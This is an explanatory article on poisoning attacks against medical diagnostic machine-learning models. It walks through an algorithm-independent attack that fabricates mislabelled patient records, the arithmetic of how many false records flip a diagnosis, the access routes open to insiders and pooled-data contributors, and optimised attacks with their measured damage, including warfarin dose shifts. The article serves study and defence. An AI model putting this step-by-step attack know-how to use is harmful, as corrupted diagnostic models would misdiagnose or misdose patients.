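# Algorithm-independent poisoning of diagnostic machine learning, and defences that track accuracy

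## What is a poisoning attack on a diagnostic model?

A diagnostic model is a computer program that estimates from a patient's data which disease, if any, the patient has. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, derives the model's rules from a training set, which consists of the records of patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. In a poisoning attack, someone adds false records to the training set or alters existing ones, without needing access to the model itself, so that the resulting model misdiagnoses later patients.

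NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues, 2015; online July 2014) described an algorithm-independent attack on healthcare models, meaning an attacker can build it without knowing which learning algorithm will process the data. The paper also introduced a defence against the attack, which is to track a model's accuracy metrics and treat a deviation as a warning.

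### Learning a diagnosis from records

Thyroid disease is a convenient example because the data are public and easy to picture. The thyroid is a gland in the neck whose hormones regulate metabolism. It produces too little hormone in hypothyroidism and too much in hyperthyroidism. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Thyroid Disease* (1986) page still offers several files of patient records from the Garavan Institute in Sydney, which the decision-tree researcher Ross Quinlan passed on in the 1980s. A related file, OpenML's *thyroid-ann* (2016), has 3,772 records for training, and a companion file has 3,428 for testing.

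Each record is a row with 21 attributes and a label, which gives the diagnosis as a normal, overactive or underactive thyroid. According to SCI2S, a research group at the University of Granada, the attributes include age, sex, pregnancy, goitre, whether the patient takes thyroxine, and several blood measurements. One of these is the level of TSH, a pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid and usually rises when the thyroid is failing.

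A decision-tree algorithm tries many yes-or-no questions about the attributes (is TSH above this value?) and keeps the one that best separates records with different labels. It repeats this within each resulting group until most records in a group share a label. A new patient's answers lead to one of these final groups, and the patient gets the most common diagnosis among its training records. Other algorithms work differently. A nearest-neighbour method, for example, finds the stored records most like the new patient and copies their label.

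These methods all treat the labels as true, and none of them checks that a record belongs to a real person. If enough training records combine a high TSH and low thyroid hormones with the label "normal", the tree's threshold will shift or the tree will grow a new branch, and some patients with failing thyroids will be classified as normal.

### Counting the errors

Developers test a model by running it on records it has not learned from and comparing its answers with the true diagnoses. They put the counts in a confusion matrix. The one below uses invented numbers for 1,000 test patients, 80 of whom have hypothyroidism.

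| True condition | Model's answer: hypothyroid | Model's answer: not hypothyroid |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothyroid (80) | 60 | 20 |
| Not hypothyroid (920) | 10 | 910 |

Accuracy is the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, (60 + 910) / 1,000 = 97%. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients it classifies as ill, 60 / 80 = 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients (here, everyone without hypothyroidism) it classifies as healthy, 910 / 920 = 98.9%. The 20 patients in the top right cell are false negatives, ill people the model classifies as healthy, and the 10 in the bottom left cell are false positives, healthy people it classifies as ill.

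Accuracy alone can mislead badly here, because most people in the data are well. In the OpenML training file, 3,488 of the 3,772 records (92.47%) are normal, and the smallest class has only 93. A program that always answered "normal" would be right for more than 92% of these patients but would never find an ill one. If an attack left the model in the table able to find only 30 of the 80 hypothyroid patients, its sensitivity would halve from 75% to 37.5%, but its accuracy would fall only from 97% to 94%.

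### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

Poisoning happens during training, whereas evasion, in NIST's classification, happens when the finished model is in use. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, for example by changing a scan very slightly, and the model gives the wrong answer for that scan. The model itself doesn't change, so the next patient's diagnosis is unaffected. A poisoned model keeps making errors until somebody replaces it, even if the attacker did nothing more after inserting the false records. Researchers have studied evasion more than poisoning. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, found that 43.8% of the studies dealt with altered inputs of this kind.

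Poisoners also differ in which errors they want the model to make. The crudest aim is to cause as many errors as possible, whoever the patient, which Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) call indiscriminate poisoning in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. This would increase both false negatives and false positives in the table above. A poisoner may instead want the model to miss hypothyroidism in particular. Hypothyroid is then the attacked class, and normal, the false diagnosis the model is meant to give, is the attacking class. Hypothyroid patients move from the top left cell of the table to the top right, while the bottom row may hardly change. An attack can also target one named patient. It would move at most one patient between cells, and none if the test set contains nobody like the target.

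The literature uses the word "targeted" for two of these aims. Cinà and colleagues, like NIST, use it for attacks on a specific set of cases, often very few. Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues use it for errors that make a specific class more likely, which could affect many patients with a disease. Their procedure can also produce arbitrary errors.

A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages. The attacker first poisons the training data to plant the fault, and later adds the trigger to the record of a patient whose result they want to be wrong. The attacker must therefore be able to alter both the training data and the patient's record, and NIST knows of no other type of attack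 that requires both. Ordinary test records do not contain the trigger, so the confusion matrix of a model with a backdoor can look the same as a clean model's.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker may know the training data without knowing the algorithm, or the reverse. Security researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing, and grey-box for anything in between. An algorithm-independent attack can be grey-box or black-box. For example, a hospital analyst who has a copy of the training set but does not know whether the developers will use a decision tree or a neural network is in a grey-box position, and a fairly strong one.

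An attacker with less access may have only statistics of the training set, such as the average and spread of TSH values among hypothyroid patients. One with no access would need substitute records, either collected elsewhere or generated. Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues report that their attack works with statistics alone and, in some cases, with no access to the training set, although less effectively. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) describes a similar trade-off for models that predict a number, such as a drug dose, instead of a class. Its statistical attack ran quickly and needed minimal information about the model. An attack that optimised the false records took longer and required more information, but could do more harm if the attacker configured it properly.

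An outside attacker probably has an easier task in medicine than in some other fields. NIST lists knowledge of the features a model uses as a common grey-box assumption, and names healthcare as a field where this matters. The features of a thyroid model are not hard to guess, because the blood tests are standard.

### What the attacker can do

An attacker who can change only the diagnosis column is limited to label flipping, which means changing labels and leaving the rest of the data as it was. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) explains that the attacker must work out which labels do the most damage, which requires at least partial knowledge of the learning algorithm. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, contrast label changes with attacks that alter the attributes but keep the correct label, and with attacks that change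 both or fabricate whole records. Fabrication gives the attacker the most freedom because he chooses both the blood values and the diagnosis.

The poisoning rate is the share of the final training set that is false. Adding 100 false records to the 3,772 in the thyroid file would make 3,872, so the rate would be 100 / 3,872, or about 2.6%. Even at that rate, the false records would outnumber the 93 genuine records of the file's rarest diagnosis.

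In healthcare, adding records is often easier than changing old ones. In *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues (2020) judge that directly manipulating the training data is difficult or even impossible in some cases, while adding new samples is relatively easy. They give no measurements, but there are plausible reasons for this. Doctors may still be treating the patient whose record is changed, and copies of the original values may exist in the laboratory's system and in letters to other doctors. Anyone who edits the record also needs permission and may leave a trace in a log. A new record has no earlier version to compare it with, and hospitals add new records throughout the day.

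The judgement seems weaker for labels. Qayyum and colleagues also observe that expert clinicians are scarce, so trainees or software usually label the training data, and that even experts disagree on well-defined diagnostic tasks. Someone working at that stage could flip a label before the record reaches the training set, and a reviewer who found it might well take it for an honest mistake.

### Fixed and evolving datasets

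The time available to an attacker depends on whether the training set is still growing. A fixed dataset, such as the thyroid files, is complete before training starts. The attacker has to insert records before the dataset is complete or tamper with a stored copy. The hospital can, at least in principle, examine the whole set once and then store it securely.

An evolving dataset keeps receiving records, and the hospital periodically retrains its model on them because patients and treatments change. The channel for new records therefore stays open by design. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* calls the injection of false data particularly easy when a model keeps learning like this. An attacker can also spread the false records over many months and, if able to query the model, check after each retraining whether the attack is working. Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues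 designed their attack for both fixed and evolving datasets.

### How false records could get in

The most obvious route for a poisoning attack is through people whose jobs already involve the data. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, personnel who document patient records, data analysts and research coordinators. The insider it describes cannot see the model's code or access the computers that train it, but the data he can enter within the limits of his job may be enough to poison the model.

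An attacker can also poison a model when institutions pool their records. Abtahi and colleagues consider 50 institutions with 20,000 records each, where one institution contributes 250 false records. These make up about 1.2% of that institution's records, which its own staff might conceivably notice, but only 0.025% of the roughly one million records in the pool. Whoever assembles the pool is therefore less likely to spot them than the staff of the institution that sent them.

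Another scenario in the same paper requires no access to hospital computers. An attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and report scripted symptoms. Clinicians or transcription software record the visits, and the health system later retrains its models on the accumulated records. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence in this scenario as low and know of no precedent for it. They present all their scenarios as projections, not documented incidents. Cinà and colleagues count Microsoft's chatbot Tay among the real cases outside medicine. Tay was meant to learn language from its users but picked up offensive statements instead.

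Chang and colleagues think that outside organisations such as health insurers may have the strongest financial motive to poison a model, though they would probably need a partner with better access. Criminals could break in through known weaknesses in image archives or through outdated versions of Windows that many hospitals still run. Chang and colleagues also list patients, for instance those who want a higher place on a surgery waiting list. Their motive fits evasion better than poisoning, because they want to change their own immediate result.

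Finally, a developer may download the false records himself. Cinà and colleagues note that many organisations cannot afford to gather and label their own data, so they use outside sources they have no particular reason to trust. Zhao and colleagues include commercial data vendors among these sources. A user may know little about such data even when no attack is suspected, as the thyroid files show. According to a note on the UCI page, Quinlan believed that two of the files, including the hypothyroid file, were corrupted. The version on OpenML came from Randolf Werner, who had obtained it from the car maker Daimler-Benz. He wrote in his description that the data differed from the files Quinlan had deposited, and that he knew no more details about them.

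## How can one attack work against many learning algorithms?

Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues propose an attack in which someone who can add records to a training set invents patients who look typical of one diagnosis but carry the label of another. The contents of these records don't depend on whether the developers will use a decision tree, a neural network or another algorithm. The team tried the attack against six algorithms.

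### The procedure

The paper's abstract gives the aims of the attack and the kinds of dataset it suits. The assumptions about the attacker, the random choice of attribute values and the false label come from a reader's brief summary from 2016, so the paper may differ in detail from the description here.

In the main version of the attack, the attacker knows the training set, has a powerful computer and can add records without arousing suspicion. The last assumption is a big one, since a hospital that compared every new diagnosis with the laboratory results might notice the records at once. The attacker may not need a powerful computer, because an ordinary laptop can generate thousands of random records in seconds, but the extra power would be useful if he wanted to train his own models and rehearse the attack on them.

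The attacker first chooses the attacked class and the attacking class. With only two possible diagnoses, choosing one determines the other. The thyroid data have three diagnoses, so there are six possible ordered pairs. Suppose the attacker chooses hypothyroid as the attacked class and normal as the attacking class.

Next he invents patients whose attributes match the attacked class. He draws each value pseudo-randomly, giving typical values a higher probability. Suppose that 70% of the hypothyroid patients in the training set are women and 75% have a TSH between 10 and 50. The program would then make an invented patient female with probability 0.7, give the patient a TSH in that range with probability 0.75, and choose the other attributes in the same way.

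The variation among the false records is probably important. If the attacker copied one hypothyroid patient 31 times, a nearest-neighbour model would change its diagnosis only for people who closely resembled that patient. A decision tree might isolate the copies with one or two splits on age and sex, leaving everyone else's diagnosis unchanged. Random values spread the false records among the genuine ones, so no simple rule separates them.

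Drawing the attributes one at a time can produce implausible records, because real attributes are correlated. For example, a program that drew sex and pregnancy separately would eventually produce a record of a pregnant man. An attacker with the whole training set can avoid this by drawing related values together.

The attacker then labels every invented patient with the attacking class. This produces records that pair the blood values of a failing thyroid with the diagnosis "normal".

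At this point the attacker could rank his candidate false records and keep only the most harmful, although the 2016 summary describes no such step. With a copy of the training set, he could add different batches of false records, train several models on each version (for example, a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour model and a small neural network), and see which batch did the most damage across all three. He would still not need to know the hospital's algorithm, but he could not be sure that the batch he chose would work as well against the hospital's model as it did against his own.

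Finally, he adds the records to the training set and waits for the developers to train the model.

An attacker who wants arbitrary errors, and does not mind which patients the model gets wrong, would naturally vary the pair of diagnoses from one record to the next. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, call these errors generic, and call an error specific when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. The attacker has to spread the same number of false records over more kinds of patient to cause generic errors, so they may be harder to cause than they sound.

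### Why the same records mislead different learners

A training set might contain 50 patients with similar symptoms and blood values, 40 labelled "ill" and 10 labelled "healthy". For a new patient like them, the estimated chance of illness is 40/50, or 80%, so a reasonable model will predict "ill".

The attacker now adds k false records with similar values and the label "healthy". The estimated chance of illness becomes

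40 / (50 + k).

With 30 false records it is 40/80, exactly half. With 31 it is 40/81, or about 49%, so "healthy" becomes the more common label and the answer changes for everyone in this group. If the whole training set has 3,000 genuine records, the poisoning rate is 31/3,031, or about 1%.

This is why the attack can carry over from one algorithm to another. Algorithms differ greatly in how they search for patterns, but all look for rules that fit the labels in the training set. After the attack, a rule that classifies these patients as ill conflicts with 41 of the 81 records, while one that classifies them as healthy conflicts with only 40, so "healthy" now fits the data better. A more powerful algorithm does not solve the problem, because it may reproduce the false majority more closely.

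The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let p be the share of genuine records that belong to the group, h the share of those with the label "ill", e the poisoning rate, and q the share of the false records that land in the group. The majority label changes from "ill" to "healthy" when

e × q > (1 − e) × p × (2h − 1).

The left side measures the false records in the group, and the right side measures the lead that "ill" had over "healthy" before the attack. In the example, all the false records are in the group, so q is 1, while p is 50/3,000 and h is 0.8. The two sides are equal at k = 30, as before.

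Each part of the condition depends on something the attacker can choose or exploit. The factor 2h − 1 is small when doctors often disagree or the tests do not separate the diagnoses well. If 30 of the 50 records said "ill" and 20 said "healthy", the attacker would need only 11 false records, but he would need 51 if all 50 said "ill". The factor p is small for rare diseases, which have few genuine records to outvote. The factor q depends on how well the invented patients imitate the attacked class. If half of them fell outside the group because their combinations of values were odd, he would need about twice as many.

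An attacker who can alter existing labels needs even fewer false records, because each flip moves a vote from "ill" to "healthy". Sixteen flips would leave 24 records labelled "ill" and 26 labelled "healthy". Adding records is therefore roughly half as efficient, but may be worthwhile where old records are hard to change.

The condition also explains why an attacker who can add only a few records would normally target a rare diagnosis. In the OpenML thyroid file, 94 well-placed false records could outweigh the entire rarest class. Outweighing the normal records would take 3,489, which would make up nearly half of the final training set. An attacker who wants to cause arbitrary errors will get more of them for the same effort among rare diagnoses and borderline patients than among people who are plainly well.

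Researchers have used the same basic idea outside medicine. *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (2023) reports that switching labels was effective against eight algorithms common in malware detection. That attack changes labels instead of inventing whole records, but works through the same shift in label frequencies.

### Keeping up with a growing dataset

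With an evolving dataset, the attacker could add the 31 records over a year, at fewer than three a month. A decision tree might keep classifying these patients as ill through several retrainings, then change its answer abruptly when the last few records arrive.

But the attacker has to keep adding false records for as long as he wants the error to last, because genuine patients keep arriving. If the hospital records 25 more patients of this kind during the year, 20 ill and 5 healthy, the lead of "ill" grows from 30 to 45, and he needs 46 false records instead of 31. At this ratio, he needs three more false records for every five new genuine patients. If the hospital drops old records whenever it retrains, it will eventually drop his too, and he will have to replace them.

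Independence from the algorithm is particularly useful to the attacker because the hospital may, over several years, replace its decision tree with a neural network or buy a model from another company. An attack designed around the details of the old model could fail after the change. But the false label frequencies remain in the data, and the new model will learn from them too.

### Attacks designed for one algorithm

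Most of the best-known poisoning attacks are instead designed for a known algorithm, and the attacker searches for the false record that would do it the most harm. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe this as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. In the inner problem, the algorithm finds the parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that best fit the training set, including the false record. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the false record that makes the resulting model perform worst on a separate set of clean cases.

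To solve the outer problem, he might take a genuine record, give it a wrong label and then adjust its values a little at a time. The gradient shows him which adjustment increases the model's error fastest. If x stands for the values in the false record, w for the parameters the algorithm learns from it and L for the error on the clean cases, the chain rule gives

change in L per change in x = (change in w per change in x) × (change in L per change in w).

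The first factor on the right depends on the learning algorithm. It measures how the trained model changes when one training record changes. An attacker who does not know the algorithm cannot calculate this factor.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, designed an attack for the support vector machine (SVM), a method that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. They derived the gradient from the mathematical properties of the SVM's optimal solution and used it to find records that significantly increased the model's errors. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, in the paper on models that predict numbers, likewise built their optimised attack specifically for linear regression.

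The older method calculates the gradient directly, which, according to Muñoz-González and colleagues, takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters and memory proportional to its square. They attacked a fairly small neural network for recognising handwritten digits, which had more than 450,000 parameters. For that network, the matrix used in the direct calculation would have over 200 billion entries and fill about 800 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Shortcuts exist, but they still require the attacker to solve the inner training problem almost exactly, which is impractical for neural networks.

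Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided this by training the model for a limited number of steps and then tracing those steps backwards. At each step back, the program recalculates the earlier parameters instead of storing them, and adds to a running total of the false record's influence. In the experiments for which they give a number, 60 to 200 steps were enough. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the method works for any algorithm that updates its parameters smoothly.

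Decision trees do not learn smoothly, because a small change in one patient's TSH may have no effect on the tree or may move a threshold and change everything below it. An attacker therefore needs another method. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) presented what they call the first white-box poisoning attack on decision trees. Their program, Timber, estimates the damage from poisoning each training record by retraining only the affected part of the tree. It starts with the records that need the least retraining, so that the attacker can stop early when the dataset is large. They also extended it to random forests, which combine many trees. This work does not carry over directly to an SVM.

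### What the optimised attacks gain

The extra work can let the attacker do more damage with each false record. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits using logistic regression, which combines the attributes into one weighted score for each class. Their optimised records almost doubled the model's error when they made up less than 6% of the training data, while random label flips had much less effect. In a smaller test with three digits and less than 1% poison, the optimised records raised the error from 2% to 4.3%, while random flips raised it to 2.1%.

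These comparisons probably understate the strength of the algorithm-independent approach, because the flips were random. An attacker who followed Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues' procedure for targeted errors would put all the false records into one group of patients. The 40/(50 + k) example depends on that concentration, since 31 false records scattered over 3,000 would hardly change the majority in any group.

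Optimisation may also give the attacker finer control over which errors occur. Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to make the model misclassify 8s as 3s. With less than 4% poison in the training data, the error rate for 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while the rate for 3s rose only slightly.

Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, compared such control with label flipping more directly. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and wanted a neural network to mistake lorries for aeroplanes while still recognising everything else. They poisoned half the training images. When they relabelled only the poisoned lorries, the network misclassified an additional 8% of lorries. Flipping the labels of all the poisoned images raised this to 18% but also harmed other classes, with an additional 33% of deer misclassified. Their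 optimised images made the network misclassify an additional 51% of lorries, while no other class lost more than about 5% in accuracy.

A poisoning rate of one half is far above what a hospital attacker could expect to achieve, but the weak result for flipped labels still shows where the argument from label frequencies runs into difficulty. Zhao and Lao started with a network that could already recognise the ten classes and retrained it for 20 passes through the data, changing the parameters only slightly each time. If the clean and poisoned halves contained similar numbers of lorries, about as many lorries were labelled "aeroplane" as "lorry", and label frequencies alone would predict roughly a draw between the two labels. The network mostly kept to the right answer, plausibly because of its earlier training.

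This could matter for hospitals that adapt a ready-made model to their own patients. In the example, the attacker's 31 records only have to outnumber 30 others, because the algorithm learns everything from one training set. If the model has already learned from a million clean records elsewhere, and the hospital's retraining changes it only slightly, the attacker may need many more records. He might not know this, because an algorithm-independent attacker does not see the learning algorithm's settings.

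### What they give up

The optimised attacks need information that an outsider may not have. Zhao and Lao normally assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, its settings and the clean training data. They report that their attack also works without this knowledge, but the attacker must still know the network's architecture and initial parameters. That may be realistic if a hospital adapts a model that anyone can download, but it is much less so if a company has developed the model privately.

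An attacker could guess the algorithm, optimise the false records against that guess and hope they work on the real model. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested this on spam and ransomware data with a small neural network and two linear methods, logistic regression and Adaline. Records optimised against one linear method damaged the other about as much. They damaged the neural network less, but still noticeably. Records optimised against the neural network had a much smaller effect on the linear methods.

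The attacker did worse with the digit-recognition network. Records designed against logistic regression had no effect on the network, and records designed against the network harmed logistic regression only about as much as random label flips did. The test used just ten false records, and even those designed for the network barely increased its errors, so it is weak evidence about larger attacks. But it suggests that an attacker who guesses the wrong algorithm can lose the whole advantage of optimisation.

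The false records may also differ in how they look. The digits that Muñoz-González and colleagues optimised against logistic regression were visibly altered, while those optimised against the neural network looked the same as the originals. In a medical record, the equivalent of a visibly altered digit might be a combination of blood values that no living patient has. The attacker can limit how far the values move, but the attack then does less damage. Values drawn from real hypothyroid patients are more likely to look ordinary, though a doctor who read the whole record might still wonder about the diagnosis.

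Optimisation seems the better choice for an attacker who knows the algorithm and can add very few records. The algorithm-independent attack suits someone who knows the patients well but knows little about the software, which probably describes more people in a hospital.

### Why the damage is unequal

The damage from an algorithm-independent attack still depends on which algorithm the developers use, because algorithms differ in which patients they treat as similar and how much weight they give those patients.

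Three simple methods, applied to the example of 50 patients, can show this. Suppose all 50 have a high TSH and low thyroid hormones, and the other 2,950 people in the training set are healthy and have neither sign. A decision tree puts the 50 into one group, and the nearest-neighbour method here uses only the most similar record. Naive Bayes, a statistical method, calculates how common each sign is among ill and healthy people, and multiplies the results as if the two signs were unrelated.

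The table gives each method's answer for new patients with both signs. The nearest-neighbour answer is based on the assumption that the false records are spread evenly among the genuine ones.

| False "healthy" records added | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all ill | 20% healthy | all ill |
| 10 | all ill | 33% healthy | all ill |
| 31 | all healthy | 51% healthy | all ill |
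| 355 | all healthy | 90% healthy | all healthy |

The first few false records cause the nearest-neighbour method to make more mistakes. The tree is unaffected until the thirty-first, and then it gets the whole group wrong. Logistic regression would behave like the tree in this simple case, because it too would estimate the chance of illness as 40/81.

Naive Bayes is much harder to poison here because of a flaw in the method. With 31 false records, 41 of the 2,991 people labelled healthy (1.4%) have a high TSH, and the same 41 have low hormones. Naive Bayes multiplies 1.4% by 1.4%, which gives a healthy person almost no chance of having both signs, even though the two nearly always occur together. The attacker needs 355 false records to overcome this error, a poisoning rate of 10.6% instead of 1%. In other data, the same tendency to count related evidence twice could help the attacker.

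Experiments also give reason to doubt that algorithms have a fixed ranking of vulnerability. When Muñoz-González and colleagues poisoned 15% of the spam data with records optimised for each algorithm, the two linear methods reached an error of up to 30% and the small neural network up to 25%. On the ransomware data, the network seemed as vulnerable as the others. Because the algorithms were the same, the difference must have come from the data.

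A linear method can misclassify a whole class of patients because it separates them all with a single boundary. Park, Weimer and Lee (2017), in *Resilient Linear Classification*, examined this with 86 training records, 37 positive and 49 negative for arrhythmia, an abnormal heart rhythm. Under both kinds of attack they considered, the SVM misclassified either every positive case or every negative one. The training set was tiny and they measured errors on the training data, so a hospital should not expect the same figures. But a false record that shifts the boundary can affect patients who do not resemble it, whereas in a decision tree the errors may stay within one group.

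An attacker who does not know the algorithm therefore has trouble deciding how many records to add. In this example, adding 31 achieves nothing if the hospital uses naive Bayes. He could add 355 to be safe, but if the hospital uses a decision tree, that is more than eleven times as many as he needs, and each extra record gives the hospital another chance to find one. An evolving dataset eases the problem, because he can start small and, if he can see the model's answers, add records until the answers change.

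## What can an attacker do with only statistics of the training data?

An attacker who has never seen a training record can still invent convincing patient records if he knows what the real patients are like on average. Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues designed their attack to work in this situation too. The most detailed tests, from 2018 and 2020, used models that predict a drug dose instead of a diagnosis. In those tests, false records generated from statistics badly damaged simple linear models but barely affected a neural network. Records of other, similar patients were more useful to the attacker than the statistics.

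### Which statistics help

To invent hypothyroid patients, the attacker needs to know how common each value is among real ones. For an attribute with two values, such as sex, a percentage is enough. For a blood test, he needs the mean and the spread, and preferably the lowest and highest values, so that he does not invent a result no laboratory would report. The number of patients with each diagnosis also helps, because he can use it to estimate how many genuine records his false ones must outnumber.

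Clinical papers publish many of these statistics, usually in a table of patient characteristics that lists the number of patients in each group, the percentage of women, and the mean and standard deviation of age and blood values. If the table has a separate column for each diagnosis, it gives the attacker most of what he needs to draw attributes one at a time. But the table describes the patients in that study, so if the hospital trained its model on its own patients, the attacker has to assume that the two groups are similar.

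These tables rarely include covariances, which show whether two attributes rise and fall together, as age and blood pressure tend to do. The 21 attributes in the thyroid file form 210 pairs, and few papers would print a number for each. Jagielski and colleagues remark in *Manipulating Machine Learning* that the mean and covariance of clean training data are typically unavailable in practice. They were criticising defences that depend on these numbers, but the covariances are probably unavailable to outside attackers as well.

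Averages can mislead even about a single attribute. Suppose a model has only two answers, "thyroid disease" and "healthy". Half of the ill patients have an underactive thyroid and a thyroxine level near 40, and the other half have an overactive one and a level near 200, while healthy people have levels between 60 and 150. The published mean for the ill patients would be 120, with a standard deviation of about 80. If the attacker draws values from a bell curve with that mean and spread, about 42% of his "ill" patients will have a normal level, and about 7% will have a level below zero. Labelling the patients with normal levels as healthy does little harm, because their levels match those of healthy people.

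Even a full set of covariances describes attributes only two at a time. For example, a disease might have three possible signs, where every patient has either exactly one sign or all three, and the four combinations are equally common. Each sign then occurs in half of the patients and each pair in a quarter, as if the signs were unrelated. An attacker who generated records from these statistics would give half of his invented patients a combination that no real patient has. Real diseases rarely follow such an exact pattern, but decision trees and neural networks can learn combinations of this kind, so the attacker would waste many false records against these models.

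### How StatP generates records

Jagielski and colleagues tested a statistical attack called StatP on regression, the task of predicting a number. Their models were versions of linear regression, which multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. They scaled every attribute, and the number to predict, to range from 0 to 1.

The attacker draws invented records from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve extended to many attributes, with the same mean and covariance as the training data. He rounds every attribute to 0 or 1, submits each record to the model and reads the prediction. He then labels the record 0 or 1, whichever makes the model's error larger. For example, an invented patient for whom the model predicts a low dose enters the training set with the highest dose.

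The rounding is effective because extreme records have the most influence on a straight line. Suppose 100 genuine patients have a single attribute x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a correct dose of 0.2 + 0.6x. The attacker adds ten false patients with a dose of 0. If he gives them all an x of 0.5, the line keeps its slope and every prediction falls by about 0.05. If he gives them an x of 1, the line tilts, so the prediction drops from 0.80 to 0.57 for patients at the high end and rises from 0.20 to 0.31 for those at the low end. Placing the ten records at 1 instead of 0.5 causes more than six times as much mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and correct doses.

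StatP does not depend on the type of regression, its settings or the individual training records, so it is algorithm-independent in much the same sense as the 2014 attack. It does require access to the model's predictions, but an attacker who wants false diagnoses could do without them, because he already knows which diagnosis his invented patients should have.

Rounding also discards much of what the attacker knew, because the means and covariances then affect only how often each attribute lands at the top or bottom of its range. Each resulting patient could have either the highest or the lowest recorded value on every blood test. If age groups are separate yes-or-no attributes, a patient could also belong to two of them or to none.

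### What optimisation adds

Jagielski and colleagues compared StatP with OptP, an attack that optimises its false records. OptP starts with randomly chosen genuine training records and moves the value to be predicted towards the opposite end of its range, usually all the way. It then follows the gradient, as in the optimised attacks on classifiers, to adjust the attributes and, in most versions, the value to be predicted. After each adjustment it retrains the model and checks whether the error has grown.

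The comparison used 1,400 records each from data on patients, loans and house prices. A third of these went into the training set, and the poisoning rate ranged from 4% to 20%. At 20%, about 117 false records would be added to 467 genuine ones. OptP raised the mean squared error to as much as 155.7 times that of a clean model, and generally did more damage than StatP.

StatP and OptP performed similarly on the patient and loan data against ridge regression, a version of linear regression that discourages large weights. In one test, on the loan data with LASSO, a version that can drop attributes altogether, StatP beat OptP by 11%. The comparison favoured OptP, because the researchers reported its best-performing configuration for each model and dataset.

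StatP generated its records for the house data in about a tenth of a second, while OptP took 337 seconds for ridge regression and 408 for LASSO. Both times are short enough for an attacker who has months to prepare, so the more important difference is that OptP requires the learning algorithm and a set of records.

Another test used false records built from a substitute dataset against a model with different training data. The errors StatP caused stayed within about 11% of those from the original attack. OptP's results varied more. On the patient data, it did 9% more damage than the original attack with LASSO and 30% more with ridge regression, but on the house data with ridge regression it did less than half as much. An attacker with the real data should be able to do at least as well as one with a substitute, so the increases suggest either that the original OptP attack had not found the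 most harmful records or that five runs were too few to average out chance.

### The warfarin doses

The patient data concerned warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients need very different doses. The models predicted each patient's weekly dose from age and other personal details, two genes, other medicines and the reason for treatment. The median dose was 30 milligrams a week.

Jagielski and colleagues report that OptP, used against LASSO with a poisoning rate of 20%, changed the predicted doses for half of the patients by 139.31% on average. Their table gives this number as the median change, which would mean that half of the patients had a change of at least that size. For the most affected tenth, the change was at least 359%. A dose cannot fall by more than 100%, so changes this large must be increases unless the program accepts negative doses. An increase of 139.31% would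 raise a dose of 30 milligrams a week to about 72.

These are OptP's results, and an attacker with only statistics should not expect to match them. The paper does not convert StatP's errors into doses. StatP may have changed some doses by comparable amounts, since the two attacks caused similar overall error in ridge regression on the patient data, but this is a guess.

The poisoning rate was also high for a hospital. At 8%, the dose still changed by 75.06% for half of the patients. The study was an experiment on a research dataset, and no patient received a dose from the poisoned model. INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for national security research, nevertheless lists it among prominent real-world cases of data poisoning, alongside Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

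The percentages do not apply to diagnosis. Linear regression usually minimises squared errors, so a record wrong by 60 milligrams counts 36 times as much as one wrong by 10. An attacker can exploit this by choosing an extreme dose. A false diagnosis cannot be made more extreme in this way, and in a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour model each false record gets one vote.

### Using other patients' records

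Two years later, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) found in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* that StatP hardly worked against non-linear models. When they poisoned 10% of the data, a neural network's mean squared error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. They attribute this to the false records lying where there are almost no real patients. A linear model fits one formula to everyone, so distant records can shift its predictions for ordinary patients, whereas a neural network can fit those records and leave its other predictions nearly unchanged.

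This agrees with the counting argument for classifiers, in which a false record matters only if it lands among the genuine records it is meant to outnumber. Some real patients are near either end of the range for a single attribute, but hardly any are extreme in all 167 attributes of the warfarin data as Jagielski and colleagues prepared them. The result is therefore evidence against StatP's rounding, which pushes attributes to their extremes, more than against using statistics in general. Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues' attack imitates typical patients, so its records should land closer to real ones, provided the statistics describe those patients well.

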